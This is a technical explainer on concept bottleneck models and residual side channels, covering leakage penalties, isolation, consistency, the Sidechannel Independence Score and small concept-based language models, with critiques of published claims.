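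Even a small amount of remaining information can matter a great deal. On the 3D shapes, the weakest penalty reduced the extra information about floor and wall colour to 2.5%, but task accuracy stayed at 100%. This is probably because the label depended on the combination of the two colours. A score can reveal that combination while revealing almost nothing about either colour alone, just as the XOR of two coin flips reveals neither flip.

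On real photographs, the penalty removed much less. Almudévar and colleagues suggest that complete removal depends on the capacity of the encoder. The penalty was also weaker for the photographs, with γ at most 0.5, compared with 5 for the artificial images. A squared penalty also doesn't remove uncertainty. If a blurred photograph leaves a 70% chance that the object is round, the penalty is smallest when the score is 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 3 = 1.2. With a 90% chance, it is smallest at 2.4, so the score still reveals how clear the photograph is.

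The comparison also doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the noise, since the standard CBM had none. Noise alone would probably not be enough, because a network can make its values so large that the noise has little effect, and the penalty prevents this.

The models with a weak or medium penalty generally improved the most when users corrected concepts, especially when users corrected only some of them. The standard CBM's error sometimes rose after several corrections.

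### Adding the subspace score to the loss

Training can also act on the output's gradients. Barbiero and colleagues add the subspace score, which is 0 when the output's gradients lie in the concept space, to the quantity that training minimizes:

task error + λ × subspace score.

The builder uses the weight λ to set how much task accuracy to give up for a lower score. This method works for any network with usable gradients, including an existing one with no bottleneck. It slows training because the score is computed from gradients, so reducing it requires gradients of gradients.

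If the concept part of the model is still learning, the subspace score can fall even though the output still depends on information it should ignore. Suppose the gradient of "round" is (1, 0) and the output's gradient is (1, 1), where the second number measures dependence on grass. The subspace score is then 0.5. Training can reduce it to 0 by removing grass from the output, which makes both gradients (1, 0), or by adding grass to the concept, which makes both (1, 1). In the second case, the output depends on grass as much as before, and the concept score now leaks information about grass. The full objective of Barbiero and colleagues allows both changes. Its separate penalty for misordered concepts discourages the second but doesn't rule it out. It is safer to keep the concept part fixed while reducing the subspace score.

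### Penalty or architecture

The alternative is to build the requirement into the model's structure, as a CBM does with f(z) = φ(c(z)). This guarantees output invariance relative to the model's own scores for every input, without a penalty. Barbiero and colleagues compared a plain network, the same network with a penalty, and a version with the requirement built in on very small problems.

The output-invariance experiment used four training points in a plane and trained the concept and the output together. It applied the penalty only at the point (0.7, 0.8). For about the first 1,000 rounds of training, the penalized network did no better there than the plain one. Its violation then fell to roughly the level of the network with invariance built in, but only near that point. In the built-in version, the concept's value determined the output across the whole plane, while in the plain network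 the two had no clear relationship.

They conclude that penalties work only approximately and only on the training distribution (the kind of data the model learned from). The experiment is a harsh test of the penalty, since nobody would expect a constraint at one point to hold everywhere. Applying it at many points, some of them far from the training data, would have been a fairer comparison. But the architecture would still have the stronger guarantee, because the result follows from the chain rule at every input, whereas a low penalty at a finite number of points doesn't guarantee anything about the inputs between them.

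A second comparison tested how well the concept scores the networks learned matched the human judgements they stood for. The plain network had the smallest average error but put the most pairs of objects in the wrong order, while the built-in version misordered the fewest. A network can have a small average error and still misorder many pairs because a tiny error is enough to reverse a close pair. If the human scores are 0.50 and 0.52 and the network gives 0.52 and 0.50, the average error is only 0.02, but the order is wrong.

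That test counted only pairs in the data, so it doesn't show whether the order holds for unfamiliar objects. This limits what the architecture can guarantee outside the training distribution. If a CBM trained on tables and lawns classifies apples on snow, its output will still depend only on its scores for "small" and "round", but the architecture doesn't ensure that the score for "round" still follows the apple's shape.

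Penalties have the advantage of being adjustable. A third comparison examined how the model combines its concepts by having the network fit noisy curves. Raising the penalty's weight from 0.00001 to 10 gradually moved the network's formula from a flexible curve toward the simple form the builders had specified. An architecture imposes that form from the start, so a builder who doesn't yet know how much the form will hurt the model's performance may want to begin with a penalty.

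### Residuals that restore accuracy

When the concepts are incomplete, a model can recover the missing information through a residual, a path to the output that bypasses the concept scores. The simplest version adds the two parts:

f(z) = F(c(z)) + r(z),

where F is the prediction from the concepts and r is the residual. In the apple classifier, F might add "small" and "round", while r raises the total for smooth skin, so that tennis balls no longer pass as apples.

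A residual can let in extra information, and it can also stop the concept part from learning. Suppose the correct output is 1, the concept part gives 0.4 and the residual gives 0.5. If training minimizes the squared error of the sum, the gradient for the concept part's output is 2 × (0.9 − 1) = −0.2. Without the residual, it would be 2 × (0.4 − 1) = −1.2. The concept part therefore gets a sixth of the correction it would get alone, and it may never learn what it could have from the concepts.

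#### Isolation

Barbiero and colleagues require isolation, which means that the residual has no influence on how the concept part trains. Training the full model and then switching off the residual has to give the same result as training the concept part alone. They achieve this with two separate losses:

L(F(c(z)), y) for the concept part, and

L(sg[F(c(z))] + r(z), y) for the residual.

Here y is the correct output, L measures the error, and sg stands for "stop-gradient", which passes on the value of F but treats it as a constant when computing gradients. In the example, the residual is trained to add the missing 0.6 to the concept part's 0.4. The concept part gets its full gradient of −1.2, as if there were no residual.

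Post-hoc CBMs, an earlier design, achieve isolation more simply by fitting the concept-based predictor first and the residual afterward.

The stop-gradient protects F, but F also depends on the concept scores. If the residual shares layers with the encoder that computes these scores, and its gradients reach those layers, training the residual can still change the scores. Preventing this completely would require a separate encoder for the residual or a second stop-gradient that keeps the residual's gradients out of the shared layers.

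#### Consistency

The second property is consistency, which came up earlier with concept interventions. If a user changes the scores from c to c′ while the input stays the same, the full model's output has to change by as much as the concept part's:

f(c′, z) − f(c, z) = F(c′) − F(c).

A residual that is simply added and doesn't receive the concept scores meets this condition automatically, because r(z) cancels when one output is subtracted from the other. Post-hoc CBMs are therefore consistent by this formula, although Barbiero and colleagues list them as not considering consistency. The condition is harder to meet when the residual also receives the scores, because it can then counteract an edit.

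Even when an edit changes the concept part's total and the full total by the same amount, it may change only one of their answers. For the apple with a total of 1.7, suppose the residual adds 1.0 for its smooth skin. Setting "round" to 0 lowers the concept part's total to 0.9, below the threshold of 1.5, so its answer changes to "no". The full total falls from 2.7 to 1.9, which is still above the threshold, so the full model's answer remains "apple". The edit lowered the full total by the required 0.8, but a user who sees only the answer would think it had no effect.

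### Measuring how much a model uses its side channel

Users of a model with a residual need to know how often the residual changes the model's answer. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) calls such a path a side channel and measures its effect with the Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS). The SIS is the share of inputs on which the model gives the same answer when the side channel's value is replaced by something that doesn't depend on the input. A score of 100% means that the side channel never changed an answer on the inputs tested.

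The score is an estimate, and its margin of error is larger than Debot and Marra report. They give a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62% for an SIS of 60% on 1,000 test images. Hoeffding's inequality, which they cite, gives a margin of about 4.3 points either way, or an interval of about 56% to 64%. A margin of 2 points would require about 4,600 images.

A high SIS can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the others. Suppose 95% of photographs show no apple, and the model takes its answers entirely from the side channel. With the side channel off, it always answers "no". Its answers with the side channel on and off agree 95% of the time, although neither set depends on the concepts. Calculating the score separately for photographs that the full model calls apples gives 0% and reveals the problem. Debot and Marra used a stricter version of the measure in one experiment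 because of such imbalance.

A model can have a low SIS and still satisfy output invariance. Suppose the label is the XOR of two concepts, and the predictor is a weighted sum, which can't compute XOR. The side channel can help by supplying "only the first is true" and "only the second is true", which the predictor then adds. The output depends only on the two concepts, so output invariance holds. But without the side channel, the predictor gives the same answer for every input, so the SIS is 50% if the four combinations of concept values are equally common. Debot and Marra would still count this against the model, because nobody has taught its users what the numbers in the side channel mean.

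#### Training for independence

Debot and Marra also penalize the difference between the two modes during training, so that the model learns to give similar predictions with the side channel on and off. They tested this on celebrity photographs, where the concepts were insufficient for the task, and on adding pairs of handwritten digits, where the concepts were sufficient.

Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their side channels, even in the addition task when their predictor was powerful enough to solve it from the concepts. Part of their low score may come from how the side channel was turned off. For these models, Debot and Marra typically used the average of the side channel's values, which the predictor may never have encountered in training. For the penalized models, they used a value learned during training.

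With the penalty, models with a powerful predictor solved the addition task while barely using the side channel. Models with a linear predictor could be accurate or independent of the side channel, but not both. When Debot and Marra gave a rule-based model suitable rules from decision trees, it was nearly perfect on both measures. The concepts already contained the answer, so the conflict between accuracy and independence in that task came from the predictor and its training.

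On the celebrity photographs, the most accurate linear model trained with the penalty reached 84.75% accuracy, and the most accurate one trained without it reached 84.94%. In the penalized model, the largest weights for judging whether someone was young were on concepts such as grey hair, while in the other model many were on unlabelled numbers in the side channel. So the penalized model relied more on concepts and was only 0.2 percentage points less accurate, although its side channel may still have had some influence.

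Isolation prevents the residual from affecting how the concept part trains, but still allows the residual to change any answer. The penalty discourages the residual from changing answers, but doesn't by itself prevent the residual from affecting the concept part's training.

### Small language models with concepts

Barbiero and colleagues tested residuals on language models small enough to train from scratch. The models shared the same core, a reduced GPT-2 architecture with four layers, 128 numbers per token and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens. They were trained on text based on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. An automated pipeline extracted 623 concepts from this text. Training covered about 82 million tokens, counting repetitions, which is tiny by current standards.

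The comparison included an ordinary, opaque model and four designs with concepts:

- A CBM predicts the next token from the concepts alone.
- A concept residual model (CRM) adds an unrestricted residual.
- A model similar to Steerling-8B has a residual that training discourages from storing concept information.
- An isolated and consistent residual model (ICRM) has isolation built in and a training objective that encourages consistency.

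The concept-to-token predictor was linear in all four and learned from the true concepts.

| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | Effect of concept edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque | 4.21 million | Reference | None possible |
| CBM | 4.92 million | More than 10 times the reference | Reference |
| CRM | 9.78 million | Within a small factor | About a third |
| Steerling-like | 6.07 million | Within a small factor | Smallest of the four |
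| ICRM | 6.02 million | Lowest of the four | About two thirds |

The last column shows how strongly editing a concept changed next-token probabilities. The ICRM's value follows from the statement that its effect was about twice the CRM's. The ICRM's effect was the same with its residual on or off, as consistency requires. The Steerling-like model isn't directly comparable because editing it means inserting a concept's vector into the early layers, so the change must pass through the rest of the network.

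Edits could also steer the text toward a topic. Barbiero and colleagues set a group of related concepts first to 0 and then to 1, and measured the total probability of the group's tokens. This probability more than doubled in the CBM and the ICRM and rose less in the CRM. In the Steerling-like model, suppressing a group brought the probability close to 0, and inserting the group raised it to about the CBM's level.

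These results are good evidence that a residual can restore most of the lost fluency without making concept edits useless, but weaker evidence for isolation. With its residual off, a fully isolated ICRM should behave like a CBM trained alone. The ICRM's perplexity was in the same range as the CBM's, but its concept edits had only about two thirds of the effect, and it recognized concepts slightly better. These differences may come from random variation, details of the training, or the residual's gradients changing the shared core, which trained together with the rest of each model. Training both models from the same random starting point and comparing their concept scores would show whether the gradients are responsible.

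### Can full accuracy and output invariance coexist?

Barbiero and colleagues conclude that one model can have both their symmetries and full expressivity (the ability to learn any relationship between input and output), and that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability "is an artefact of model design". They add in their abstract that their language models match equivalent opaque models without compromising interpretability.

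The language results don't quite support the word "match". According to the detailed account, residuals close most of the gap in perplexity, so some remains. The ICRM also had 43% more parameters than the opaque model, counting those that training doesn't change. An opaque model of the same size might have been further ahead.

The larger problem is that output invariance and full accuracy contradict each other when "small" is the only concept. Invariance requires the same answer for plums and kiwis, but full accuracy requires different ones, so no design can satisfy both with a single output. The inequality that Barbiero and colleagues derive leads to the same conclusion.

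A residual model avoids the contradiction by having two outputs. With the residual off, the output depends only on the concepts. Turning the residual on improves accuracy but makes the output also depend on texture, grass or whatever else the residual has learned, so output invariance holds only for the concept part. In their comparison of methods, Barbiero and colleagues nevertheless say the ICRM has output invariance built into its architecture. They say the CRM lacks it because its residual feeds the prediction without any constraint. The ICRM's residual also feeds the prediction, although its training and its response to edits are constrained.

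Isolation and consistency don't limit what an unedited answer can depend on. Any opaque model g can be combined with a separately trained concept part F by defining the residual as r(z) = g(z) − F(c(z)). The sum F(c(z)) + r(z) then equals g(z), so the combined model gives the same answers as the opaque one. It is isolated because F was trained alone, and it is consistent if the residual stays fixed while a user edits the scores. But if g recognizes apples by the grass, the combined model does too.

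Interpretability claims of this kind can also draw attention to the wrong part of a model. In its discussion of the symmetry approach as a whole, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns of a "streetlight effect", in which researchers may overlook structure that doesn't respect human-interpretable symmetries, even when it affects what the model does. In a residual model, such structure is mostly in the residual, and users can't tell what the residual contains from accurate concept scores.

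The claim holds in a narrower form. If the concepts contain everything the task needs, a suitable predictor can be both accurate and invariant, as the digit-addition experiment suggests. If they don't, a residual model can still produce two outputs for the same input, one with the residual and one without. A hospital could run each scan both ways and send the cases where the answers differ to a doctor. If the SIS is 85%, the answers differ for 15 of every 100 scans. For the other 85, the concept part alone gives the same answer, so a doctor can trace how the concept scores lead to it.
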